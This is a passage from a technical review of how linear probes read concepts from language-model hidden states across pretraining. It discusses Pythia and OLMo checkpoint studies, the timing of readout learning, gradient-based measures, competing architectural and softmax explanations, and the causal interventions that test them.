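*Concepts Whisper* provides the most direct evidence against reading middle-layer directions off the output layer. Its score is positive when a concept's direction lies mainly along the dimensions with the most variance, and negative when it lies mainly along those with the least. In the readout, concept differences averaged about +0.07 and random token differences about −0.10, and the gap was significant in all four models tested. In the hidden states, the concept score was −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.171 at a later layer and −0.277 at the last.

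The same concepts lie towards opposite ends of the variance spectrum in the two places, and the gap develops as the network processes the text. This also counts against the matched representation that Jiang and colleagues expect, since the gap is widest at the last layer, where their theory should fit best. The gap does not rule out linear concepts in the middle layers. A readout difference acts like a probe's weights, so by Yao and colleagues' distinction it can point in a different direction from a difference between states even when a concept is perfectly linear.

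## Probe accuracy from initialization through pretraining

If a model's next-word log-odds create the linear structure in its hidden states, that structure should not appear before the log-odds do. A series of checkpoints can show which came first, but comparing only the untrained network and the finished model cannot, because both changes happen between them.

A series of checkpoints also narrows down the explanations for a rise in probe accuracy, because a rise between two neighbouring checkpoints must come from something that changed between them. Factors that stay the same throughout, such as the prompts and the probe-fitting method, cannot explain when the rise happens.

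The Pythia models suit this kind of study because each has 154 public checkpoints, taken at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. All sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so step 512 comes after roughly a billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of training.

### What a probe reads from Pythia at step 0

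*Learning to Read Out* probed the last hidden state at the end of each prompt on tasks with two possible answers. The table shows results for eight of these tasks in Pythia-6.9B. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model itself assigns the correct answer a higher logit than the wrong one. Chance is 0.50 throughout.

| Prompt | Answers (correct, wrong) | Probe, step 0 | Probe, final step | Model's own answer, final step |
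|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are, is | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The judge by the street | appears, appear | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The author that admires the senators | likes, like | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The author that the senators admire | likes, like | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to | Jane, Lisa | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
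| Which is greater, 64 or 84? Answer: | 84, 64 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Which is smaller, 64 or 84? Answer: | 64, 84 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 84 is greater than 64. True or False? Answer: | True, False | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

On the number tasks, the probe scored 0.86 to 0.89 at step 0, before the model had read any text. Without that baseline, the results would look like evidence that the model has the answer but fails to give it. The prompts use 1,000 pairs of numbers between 2 and 99, so each number occurs in about 20 pairs. The researchers split the data by pair, so individual numbers appear in both training and test prompts. They conclude that the probe probably learns a value for each number from its token identity, and that these tasks do not show that Pythia encodes the comparison.

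The probe also needs information about which number came first, and the task with names shows that an untrained network provides it. The prompts in that task come in pairs that contain the same words, and only the order of the names determines the answer, yet the probe scored 0.92 at step 0. Random attention is expected to leave only a weak trace of word order. The score is well above what that would predict, probably because Pythia-6.9B has many layers and the prompts use only 22 names.

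Probe accuracy on simple agreement starts near chance, at 0.60 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.45 in Pythia-1B. The prompts use 20 nouns, and the split holds out whole nouns, so accuracy should be low under the word-identity account. With so few nouns, both scores are compatible with chance. On prompts with relative clauses, accuracy is already 0.73 at step 0 in the larger model, so a later high score there is only partly due to training.

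### Agreement at step 512

The researchers then compared the probe with the model's own answers at 24 checkpoints. The next table covers tasks on which the probe's accuracy starts within 0.1 of chance. "Best other readout" decodes the step-512 states with the readout of another intermediate checkpoint. The researchers chose that checkpoint using half of the prompts and scored it on the other half.

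| Model and prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, The keys to the cabinet | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, The judge by the street | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 6.9B, Katherine can't help (herself, himself) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
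| 1B, The keys to the cabinet | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B, The judge by the street | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 1B, The author that admires the senators | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

At step 512, a linear probe separates singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model chooses between "are" and "is" no better than chance. Probes on the words of the prompt and on random Gaussian vectors stay near chance.

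A made-up example with two-dimensional states shows how this can happen. Suppose plural subjects give the state (1, 0.2) and singular subjects give (−1, 0.2). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If the readout difference w_are − w_is is (0, 1), the log-odds of "are" over "is" are 0.2 in both cases, so the model always answers "are" and is right half the time. Training can bring the model's accuracy up to the probe's by turning the readout difference towards (1, 0), by moving the states apart along (0, 1), or both.

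The probe's lead over the model's own answers is short and does not appear on every task. On the two simpler agreement tasks, the model's accuracy has already risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint, so the probe is ahead at only one checkpoint and the true length of its lead is unknown. On the choice between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's own answers improve together.

These prompts also test less grammar than their names suggest. In the simplest set, the noun after the subject is always singular, so a probe only has to detect a plural noun anywhere in the prompt. In the other agreement sets, the subject is always the first noun, so a probe can succeed by favouring the earlier noun. A probe on the step-512 states could therefore succeed even if training had only made the vectors of plural nouns similar and the layers above had passed them on. Prompts in which the subject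 comes second would show whether the states contain more than that.

### Decoding old states with new readouts

A logit h·w can change between two checkpoints for three reasons:

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The readout swap isolates the middle term by multiplying the hidden states of checkpoint t by the readout of checkpoint s. Because the states stay fixed, any change in the answers comes from the readout.

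Swapping readouts does not help with agreement at step 512. None of the intermediate readouts gets the answers right from the step-512 states, although some of them work perfectly on the states of their own checkpoints. A slow readout is therefore only part of the explanation, and the states also had to change before the model could answer.

By step 1,000 the choice of readout matters. Pythia-1B answers 80.0 percent of the simple agreement prompts correctly with its own readout and 92.5 percent with the final readout. For "The keys to the cabinet", the step-1,000 readout gives "is" the higher logit, while the final readout applied to the same state favors "are". When the researchers rotated the whole final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. Since a rotation leaves the angles between word vectors unchanged, the gain must have come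 mostly from the readout turning as a whole relative to the states, rather than from new groupings of words within it.

The researchers fitted a dictionary of directions to the readout and found that only eight carry the agreement answer. Deleting these eight from the final readout's reconstruction lowered accuracy on the step-1,000 states from 90.0 to 48.7 percent, and keeping only these eight gave 93.8 percent.

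Early in training, the readout for next-word prediction appears to lag behind the states, mostly in languages that Pythia rarely saw. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 nats on step-256 states and by 0.15 on step-512 states. The 1.50-nat gain comes almost entirely from languages other than English, which makes up only 2.3 percent of that text but nearly all of Pythia's training data. In English, the step-1,000 readout raised the loss on step-256 states by 0.73 nats, and no readout lowered it by more than 0.05.

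### The readout's own timetable

To find out when the readout changes, the researchers described each word's readout vector at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few directions from one shared dictionary. This let them follow each direction through training and measure, for example, how fast it rotates and how much it grows. They combined six such measures into a score that is high only when all six are high at the same time.

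In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the score peaks between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. This peak is higher than those the researchers got by randomly shifting the six measures in time (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest), and 20 of 21 dictionaries gave the same window. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training text, the score peaks 1 to 3 percent of the way through the first training stage, but the peak is not significantly higher than those from random shifts (p = 0.12). Simpler measures that use no dictionary show the largest movement of Pythia's readout slightly earlier, in the interval ending at step 256 or 512.

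The readout learns word meanings around the same time. The researchers trained probes on the readout vectors of Pythia-160M to pick out 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, and tested them on words outside the training set. Median accuracy rose from 0.499 at step 0 to 0.874 at the end of pretraining. All 35 categories passed the researchers' threshold by step 1,000, and 34 did when the researchers kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the train-test split.

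The researchers also shifted the timing by changing only the readout's learning rate in small models of 31 million parameters, trained from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens. The typical dictionary direction was largest at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. Halving the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, did not change the timing.

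In these runs, the probe predicts which of four frequency classes the next word belongs to, and its accuracy is compared with that of the class of the model's most probable word. The early gap between the two was largest with the slowest readout and smallest with the fastest. It closed by step 1,024 in every run except the one with the slowest readout, where it closed by step 2,048. Final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another, so part of the delay between what a probe can decode and what a model outputs depends on a training setting that hardly affects the final loss. There was only one run for each setting, and the readout in these models holds 42 percent of all weights, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B.

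### Where the loss gradients point

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* examines the training signal, which is the gradient g of each prediction's loss with respect to every hidden state. This gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the state would raise the loss fastest. Concept Energy measures how much of the gradient falls on the directions that a probe uses to read a concept.

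The researchers start from the weights of a linear probe and take the subspace that they span, with k directions and an orthonormal basis U. They then compute the share of the squared gradient inside that subspace, summed over about 8,000 positions in text:

π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖².

A random subspace with k of the d available directions would on average receive a share of k/d. The next quantity, called Optimization Engagement, compares the actual share with this value, and Concept Energy subtracts the same quantity for the probe of the control task:

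OE = log₂ [ π / (k/d) ]

CE = OE(real task) − OE(control task).

A part-of-speech probe with 16 tags spans 15 of the 1,024 directions in Pythia-410M. If its subspace receives four times the random share, its OE is 2. If the control probe's subspace receives twice the random share, its OE is 1, and Concept Energy is 1. Both probes have the same number of directions, so k/d cancels and Concept Energy is the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares.

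The control probe's subspace also received more than the random share for named entities and for broad categories of nouns and verbs, so the subtraction matters. Subtracting also makes the measure less sensitive to the quality of the probe. When the researchers fitted part-of-speech probes to between a quarter and a sixty-fourth of the data, the peak of OE rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, while the peak of Concept Energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value.

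Across the 12 concepts, 55 percent of the values in Pythia-410M and 59 percent in Pythia-1B were positive in the first 32 steps, close to chance. From step 64 onward, 87 and 90 percent were positive. The effects are modest. In Pythia-410M, the median value after step 64 was 0.38 for parts of speech, which means the real subspace received about 1.3 times as much of the gradient as the control. The median was 1.01 for the log-probability of a word on its own, a ratio of about 2, and 0.08 for a word's depth in the syntax tree, a ratio of 1.06.

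The main finding is that the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before or at the same time as the steepest rise in selectivity for all 12 concepts in the smaller model and for 11 of 12 in the larger one. The researchers count the two as simultaneous if they are less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The result is weaker under other definitions of when the energy arrives.

| Date of the Concept Energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier, same, later | Pythia-1B: earlier, same, later |
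|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest value | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Point where half of the total has accumulated | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

The ordering is suggestive at best, because about 45 percent of the individual layer curves have more than one peak, and the first of several peaks is bound to be early. For parts of speech, the concept with the cleanest single peak, the two events happened at almost the same time in Pythia-410M. This was still true when the researchers took the energy from probes fitted to one half of the data and the selectivity from probes fitted to the other half.

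For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, selectivity rises most steeply at about step 297, energy first peaks at step 357, and the model's accuracy on a grammar benchmark rises most steeply at step 1,414. The last two steps are not strictly comparable because the benchmark covers more constructions than the probe does. Still, the order matches that in the larger Pythia models, where a probe could detect agreement at step 512 and the models got it right later.

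Probe accuracy can also hold steady while a model's output changes. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen found in 2022 that language models first learn how common each word is and only later use the context. The output of Pythia-410M was closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but a probe could read word frequency from the hidden states just as well afterward.

### When probe accuracy stops rising

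Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at 37 checkpoints between steps 0 and 36,000. Each probe separates two versions of a sentence that differ in one or two words or in word order. He averaged hidden states over each sentence and accuracy over all 16 layers, then dated each property to the first checkpoint where mean accuracy reached 0.70. The table compares these dates with the score of a classifier that uses only weighted word counts.

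| Property | Example of the contrast | Word counts alone | Accuracy first reaches 0.70 | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | betrayed, greeted | 0.86 | step 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | excellent, terrible | 0.80 | step 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral status that depends on context | lied to protect, lied to humiliate | 0.63 | step 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical word order and form | handed the finished, handed finished the | 0.59 | step 6,000 | 0.77 |

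The easier a property is to read from word counts, the earlier the probe finds it and the higher its final score. Reblitz-Richardson therefore does not treat the order in which the probe finds properties as evidence of how complex the concepts are.

The first row also shows that comparing against an untrained network can overstate how much training adds. The probe for morally loaded words scored 0.586 at step 0 and reached 0.94 by step 4,000, a gain of about 36 points from step 0 but about 8 over the word-count classifier. The untrained network does worse than word counts here, probably because one distinctive word is hard to find in an average over a sentence of random vectors when the probe has only a few hundred training sentences.

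To test whether the model represents moral status beyond particular words, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types of sentence from the context-dependent set and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others. The probes scored 0.55 on the fourth type at step 0, passed the word-count classifier's 0.60 by step 2,000, reached 0.78 at step 5,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000. This is the clearest case in these studies of structure that is absent from an untrained network and develops gradually, since neither memorized words nor random mixing would carry over to the fourth type.

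Probe accuracy for morally loaded words hardly changed after step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson looked for later change by adding random noise to the hidden states and recording how much noise it took to ruin the probe. That amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. He found that the fall mostly reflects a change in the size of the hidden states, since the value was nearly flat after he rescaled them. He also mentions a 2024 study by Chen Qian and colleagues that applied probes for five aspects of trustworthiness to 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model.

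Probe accuracy does not always saturate early in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Pythia models for an association set up in the prompt, with six possible answers and a chance level of 0.167. Accuracy rose over training in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it stayed flat and ended at or below chance. When a property depends on an ability that small models lack, a probe cannot decode it from those models at any checkpoint.

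### Does the early probe score count against the softmax?

At step 512 the agreement probe is nearly perfect, while the log-odds of "are" and "is" are uninformative. On one reading, this suggests that the linear structure does not come from the output log-odds. Jiang and colleagues derive parallel directions from log-odds that the model has already learned, or from a training process in which states and readout become aligned. Neither would produce a state that separates singular from plural along a direction that no tested readout uses. The structure must then have another source, such as the statistics of the text or the way the architecture combines word vectors.

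The other reading starts from the gradient of the softmax loss with respect to the last hidden state:

∂L/∂h = Σ_v p(v | x) w_v − w_next,

where w_next is the readout vector of the word that actually came next. A training step moves the state against this gradient, towards the vector of the next word and away from the average vector that the model's current predictions imply. This happens from the first step, when all the readout vectors are still random. Two contexts with similar continuations are pushed in similar directions, so the objective can sort contexts into groups long before the model predicts well. The loss reaches earlier layers through the same gradient, multiplied by the response matrix J(x)ᵀ.

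If this reading is right, it is unclear why the model's own readout fails at step 512, since moving a state towards the vector of "are" should also raise the logit of "are". The useful training signal may have come from other positions in the sentence. Plural nouns tend to precede the same words, so the loss makes the states at "keys" and "books" similar. Attention, which is still close to an even average, would then carry what these states share to "cabinet", where the model has not yet learned to use it to choose the verb.

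This conjecture could be tested by keeping the step-512 word embeddings and randomly reinitializing the layers above them. If the probe still scored about 0.93, the agreement result would mostly reflect learned word vectors. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a related baseline to study semantic roles, or who did what to whom in a sentence. It trains the word embeddings and output layer of a transformer whose other layers stay random, and attributes to pretraining only a pretrained model's improvement over this baseline.

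The two readings differ in what they predict for other measurements.

| Measurement | If the structure does not come from the next-word objective | If gradients of the softmax loss create it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score and the model's own answers | The probe can lead by any margin | The probe can lead, but only after gradients have begun to separate the contexts | The probe leads by one checkpoint on simple agreement and not at all on "herself" and "himself" |
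| Share of the loss gradient on the concept's directions | No reason for it to be high before the probe score rises | High at or before the rise | At or before for 23 of 24 cases with the first peak, 18 of 24 with the half-way point |
| A faster or slower readout | The probe score rises at the same step | The rise moves with the readout | The gap moves, which either reading allows |
| Concepts that do not help to predict the next word | They become linear like the others | They stay near the untrained score | No direct test |

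The gradient evidence favours the training objective as an explanation for linear structure, but it is far from decisive. A large share of the gradient along a direction shows that the loss is sensitive to that direction, but this could be because the model already represents the concept there. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compared a probe on the full hidden state with one restricted to directions derived from gradients. The full probe's lead grew over training in all five model sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the gradient directions showed no clear trend towards the directions that separate the six answers. The paper cautions that a probe may do worse on a restricted space for other reasons, but the result does not fit a simple account in which structure accumulates along the gradient directions.

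Even strong gradient evidence would point only to next-word training as a whole, because any objective sends gradients into the hidden states. Varying the readout learning rate would be a more specific test. In the 31-million-parameter runs, this would require measuring the step at which the probe score rises separately from the model's own accuracy. If a fourfold higher readout learning rate made concepts readable earlier, the readout would be helping to shape the hidden states. If it only made the model's answers improve earlier, the readout would be learning to use structure that formed without it.

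## Separating the training objective from architecture, data and optimizer

Researchers can change individual parts of a training run, such as the readout's learning rate, while holding the rest fixed. Comparing a network before and after training is much cruder, and how much it shows depends on how strong a claim someone makes for next-token training.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest claim is that linear probes can read concepts from hidden states only because of next-token training through the softmax. A weaker claim is that this training explains only the probe accuracy a trained network gains over an untrained one. Jiang and colleagues instead prove a claim about geometry, that training makes the difference vectors for a concept parallel in their simplified model.

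| Claim about next-token training | If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one | If the untrained network scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| It explains all linear decodability | The claim is false for that property | The claim is still false if the untrained score is above chance |
| It explains the gain over the untrained network | There is no gain to explain, unless the probe is near its ceiling or the labels don't fit the representation | There is a gain, but any part of training could be the cause |
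| It makes difference vectors parallel | The claim is untouched, because the cosines can still be zero before training | The claim is untouched, because a higher probe score does not require parallel differences |

The strongest claim is that the training objective explains all of a probe's accuracy above chance. It fails for most of the properties tested, because probes on untrained networks already beat chance. A defender could reply that these probes only memorized words, and restrict the claim to words the probe has not seen. On those words, the scores of untrained networks fall towards chance, so the claim becomes almost the same as the claim that the objective explains the gain over an untrained network.

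The claim that the softmax causes the gain over an untrained network is harder to test, because the gain shows only that training matters. To attribute it to the softmax, a researcher needs to compare two trained networks that differ only in the output layer.

### The architectural account

Saurez and colleagues argue that the architecture forces features to be linear. They call a feature f communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and if some fixed weighting φ of the logits recovers its value in every context c:

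φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)),

where W is the readout matrix and g assigns a number to each value of the feature. If u stands for the vector Wᵀφ, the condition is u·h(c) = g(f(c)). Two contexts with the same value of f then have the same dot product with u, so their states differ only in directions perpendicular to u. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about f lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

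Most of this conclusion follows from the definition of a communicable feature. A vocabulary of 50,000 words is much larger than a hidden state with 4,000 entries, so for practically any readout matrix and any vector u, some weighting of the logits produces u. A feature is therefore communicable through the readout whenever a perfect linear probe for it exists. The theorem does not explain why a property such as the subject's grammatical number should have such a probe.

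An untrained transformer also satisfies the theorem's assumptions because it has the same residual stream and linear output layer. If 1,000 contexts have linearly independent states, even random labels meet the definition on that set.

The theorem also does not guarantee parallel difference vectors. In the made-up arrangement B from the first section, a linear probe reads gender perfectly, so gender is communicable and its invariant subspace is the first axis. But king − queen is perpendicular to man − woman, because the theorem does not restrict the second coordinate.

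Saurez and colleagues give a separate argument for why concepts share directions. A readout with 50,000 words and 4,000 dimensions cannot make every word's vector perpendicular to all the others. They argue that the most efficient solution is to build each word's vector from a smaller set of shared features, so that "cat" and "dog" both contain a direction for mammals. This is an argument about what training favours, because an untrained readout has the same numbers of words and dimensions, but its random vectors share no such features.

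Their experiments also suggest that architecture is not enough to explain the linear structure. If the account is right, the state for the word "France" should point in the same direction as the states for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues tested this by assigning each description to the class word whose direction it matched best. With six classes of animals, where chance is 17 percent, the best single attention head scored 84 percent in LLaMA3-8B and 25 percent in GPT-2 Small. Both models have the linear interfaces that the theorem requires, so the difference must come from size, training or design details that the theorem ignores.

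Some features are not linear even in trained networks. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained networks on a simple copying task and found that they stored the sequence in onion-like layers that no linear map could read. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites this work and proposes a sparse autoencoder for such cases. Saurez and colleagues accept that features which act through nonlinear steps, such as attention scores, may not be linear.

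### A nonlinear output head

To test their account, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They replaced the usual linear readout with a small nonlinear network (an MLP head) and trained a linear probe on the same hidden states without letting its gradients affect the transformer.

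The MLP head reached about 95 percent accuracy on validation examples, and the linear probe reached about 20 percent, compared with about 1 percent for guessing. Earlier work had found that transformers often solve modular arithmetic by arranging numbers in a circle, so that an arithmetic step becomes a rotation. The embeddings in this run showed no circle. The circle appeared with other random seeds, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs.

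The result fits both the architecture and the training-dynamics accounts, though Saurez and colleagues present it as evidence for architecture. An MLP head in effect adds a feed-forward step before the linear readout. If the loss was still cross-entropy through a softmax, as their description suggests, the log-odds of two answers were linear in the last layer of the head but no longer in the transformer's final state. So the log-odds argument of Jiang and colleagues doesn't predict linear structure in that state either.

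The experiment is more informative about intermediate layers, because it shows that a network can predict well even when a linear probe can read little of the state one nonlinear step below the readout. This is evidence against the general claim that softmax training makes earlier layers linear. There is more reason to expect linearity there in an ordinary transformer, because its residual stream carries each state past the feed-forward step, while the experiment's head presumably had no such bypass.

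In the runs where the circle appeared, linear structure formed without a linear readout on the hidden state, which is a problem for both accounts. The arithmetic itself or the optimizer may make the circle more likely. Training networks from the same seeds with a linear head would show how much the readout adds to that tendency.

### Changing one factor at a time

Zhang and Bowman's comparison of training objectives comes closest to a controlled experiment on language. Their autoencoders also had a softmax over words, but they did no better than the untrained network when the probe was trained on all its data. A softmax is therefore not sufficient to make grammar easier for a probe to decode.

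Next-word prediction does not seem necessary for linear structure either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* lists studies that found directions for lighting, facial features and scene layout in vision models, which don't learn by predicting the next word. These findings don't rule out the softmax as a cause, because many vision models use one. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with captions through a softmax over the candidates.

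Static word embedding models have no stack of layers, only one fixed vector per word, learned from the words that occur near it. GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning introduced in 2014, also has no softmax. It uses weighted least squares to fit the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus an offset for each word, is close to the logarithm of how often the words occur together. Its vectors are well known for analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen.

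So difference vectors can be roughly parallel without a softmax or a deep network. But GloVe still fits dot products to logarithms of frequencies, which is the most important property in the argument of Jiang and colleagues. They note that their argument continues earlier work on word embeddings. The comparison suggests that what matters is fitting dot products to log-frequencies, and that a softmax is one way to do this.

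Static vectors are also a useful baseline for probes. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses 300-dimensional vectors trained on English Wikipedia as a baseline for studies that decode facts about the world from language models. If a linear decoder does as well on static vectors as on a language model's hidden states, then word co-occurrence is enough to explain the score. The untrained baseline cannot reveal this, because its random vectors contain no information about which words occur together.

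Shuffling the words in each training sentence changes the data but keeps the objective. In 2021, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues trained masked language models, which fill in missing words, on sentences shuffled this way. The models still did surprisingly well on some syntactic probes. Those scores cannot depend on having learned normal word order, so they probably reflect which words tend to occur together.

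| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained network | Everything that training does | Architecture, input, probe | Training as a whole |
| Zhang and Bowman's objectives | Which words the network predicts, and from what | Architecture, softmax over words, largely the text | The prediction task |
| MLP head of Saurez and colleagues, against the same seeds with a linear head | The form of the readout | Task, transformer layers, optimizer | Whether a linear readout is needed |
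| Simulations of Jiang and colleagues | No layers and no natural text | Softmax, gradient descent | Whether the softmax and gradient descent suffice for lookup tables |
| GloVe | No layers and no softmax | Dot products fitted to log-frequencies | Whether the softmax itself is needed for parallel differences |
| Static vectors as a probe baseline | No layers and no context | Text statistics | What the language model adds to word associations |
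| Shuffled text | Word order | Architecture, objective, word frequencies | The contribution of syntax in the data |
| A different optimizer | The path that training takes | Architecture, text, loss | The implicit bias of gradient descent |

Evidence on the optimizer is thin. Jiang and colleagues also obtained nearly parallel vectors with Adam, but only in their simulations.

The table has no row for a transformer that keeps its linear readout but loses the softmax, although this comparison would separate the two accounts best. Suppose the probability of a word were proportional to the square of its score, (h·w)², instead of the exponential. The log-odds of "are" and "is" would then be

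2 log |h·w_are / h·w_is|,

which is not linear in h. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues would no longer apply, but the readout would still be a matrix, so the theorem of Saurez and colleagues would apply unchanged. If such a model, trained on the same text and with a similar loss at the end, had difference vectors as parallel as those of an ordinary model, the softmax would not be their source.

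### How often a fact appears in the text

Within one model, some relations are much more linear than others, although the architecture, objective and optimizer are the same. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the training text explains the difference.

They studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", in which a relation links a subject to an object. Let s be the hidden state at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o the final state from which the model predicts "trumpet". For each relation they fitted one matrix W and one offset b, so that

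o ≈ W s + b

for every subject. W is the average, over eight examples, of the matrix that describes how o responds to small changes in s. They then multiplied W by a constant chosen for each relation, because the average underestimates the slope.

This is a third meaning of "linear", besides probes and parallel differences. It is close to the premise that the softmax account lacks for middle layers, that the response matrix J(x) stays nearly the same from text to text. A good fit shows that, for one relation and one style of prompt, a single average matrix can replace the individual ones.

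Merullo and colleagues judged each fit mainly by its causality score, which is how often edits made with the fitted map changed the model's answer as intended. For example, they edited the state at "Miles Davis" so that the model should answer "guitar". A simpler measure is how often the linear map and the model predict the same word. This measure is misleading early in training, and would be for an untrained network, because a model that predicts one word for every input is easy to imitate.

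They fitted these maps for about two dozen relations in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints, and in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For OLMo, they also counted how often each subject and object had appeared together in a training sequence up to each checkpoint, which meant searching about 2 trillion tokens.

Subject-object co-occurrence had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference, since relations above the threshold were very likely to have good linear maps already at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens.

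The link was strong enough that a regression could use the quality of a relation's linear map in OLMo to estimate how often objects occurred in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65 percent of objects, compared with 42 percent for a regression that used the model's confidence and accuracy.

The most informative exception is the relation between a star and its constellation, whose pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B answered 84 percent of these questions correctly, but the causality score was 44 percent. A model trained with a softmax can evidently recall facts without a linear map of this kind.

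These results show that the objective alone does not determine which relations become linear, but they don't establish that frequency causes linearity, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data. The model also knows frequent facts better, and the correlation between causality and accuracy is 0.74 in OLMo-7B. Frequent relations may differ in other ways, such as how many possible answers they have. Training two copies of a model, one on text with extra sentences about stars and constellations, would directly test whether frequency causes linearity.

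Even a causal effect of frequency would be compatible with the softmax account, because the loss can adjust the weights at each co-occurrence, so the model gets more training on frequent facts. Merullo and colleagues accept Jiang and colleagues' argument that the objective encourages linear structure, and propose that frequency explains why this structure forms for some concepts but not others.

### Do interventions settle the matter?

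Many researchers respond to the weaknesses of probing by changing the hidden state and observing the output. If altering a direction changes the model's answer, the network uses that direction, which a probe score cannot show. In the two-dimensional example of the step-512 states, a probe can perfectly distinguish the singular state from the plural one, but replacing the singular state with the plural one at that layer leaves the log-odds of "are" over "is" unchanged.

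Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took a published probe for whether a statement is true and told the model to answer deceptively. They then ranked the directions of a sparse autoencoder by alignment with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the difference between the "True" and "False" logits responds to them. The top 100 directions in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

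When Tiwari and colleagues removed directions that were high on both lists, the model's answer flipped in 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on how many they removed. Removing directions that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6 percent of answers, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Part of this gap follows from the design, because the shared directions were chosen partly for their effect on the output. The probe ranking also ignores how active a direction is, and removing an inactive direction does nothing. When they took activity into account, removing the probe's directions flipped 17.6 percent of answers.

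#### When an intervention succeeds too easily

Interventions also need baselines, because researchers usually search for the part of the state to change, and the search itself can make the intervention succeed. Sutter and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration by using nonlinear maps to intervene successfully on untrained language models. For sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", they tested an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. If a researcher copies this variable from one prompt into another with the opposite order, the answer should switch to the other name.

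To find the variable, they trained a reversible map that transforms the hidden state, swaps some of the transformed coordinates between two prompts, and converts the result back. They trained the map to make the network then give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The state of an untrained network still identifies the prompt, so a powerful map can compute the right answer, and training can search for a state that makes the network produce it.

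Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any algorithm and any network under certain conditions. The most important are that the network solves the task, that different inputs have different hidden states, and that every layer has some hidden state leading to each possible output. The method worked on the untrained networks even though they don't solve the task.

Linear maps were a much better test. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they came close to perfect only after full training and roughly followed the model's accuracy, which starts to rise around step 3,000. They sometimes did better than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. The nonlinear maps also failed when the test prompts used names absent from training, just as a probe on an untrained network fails on new words.

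#### Control tasks for interventions

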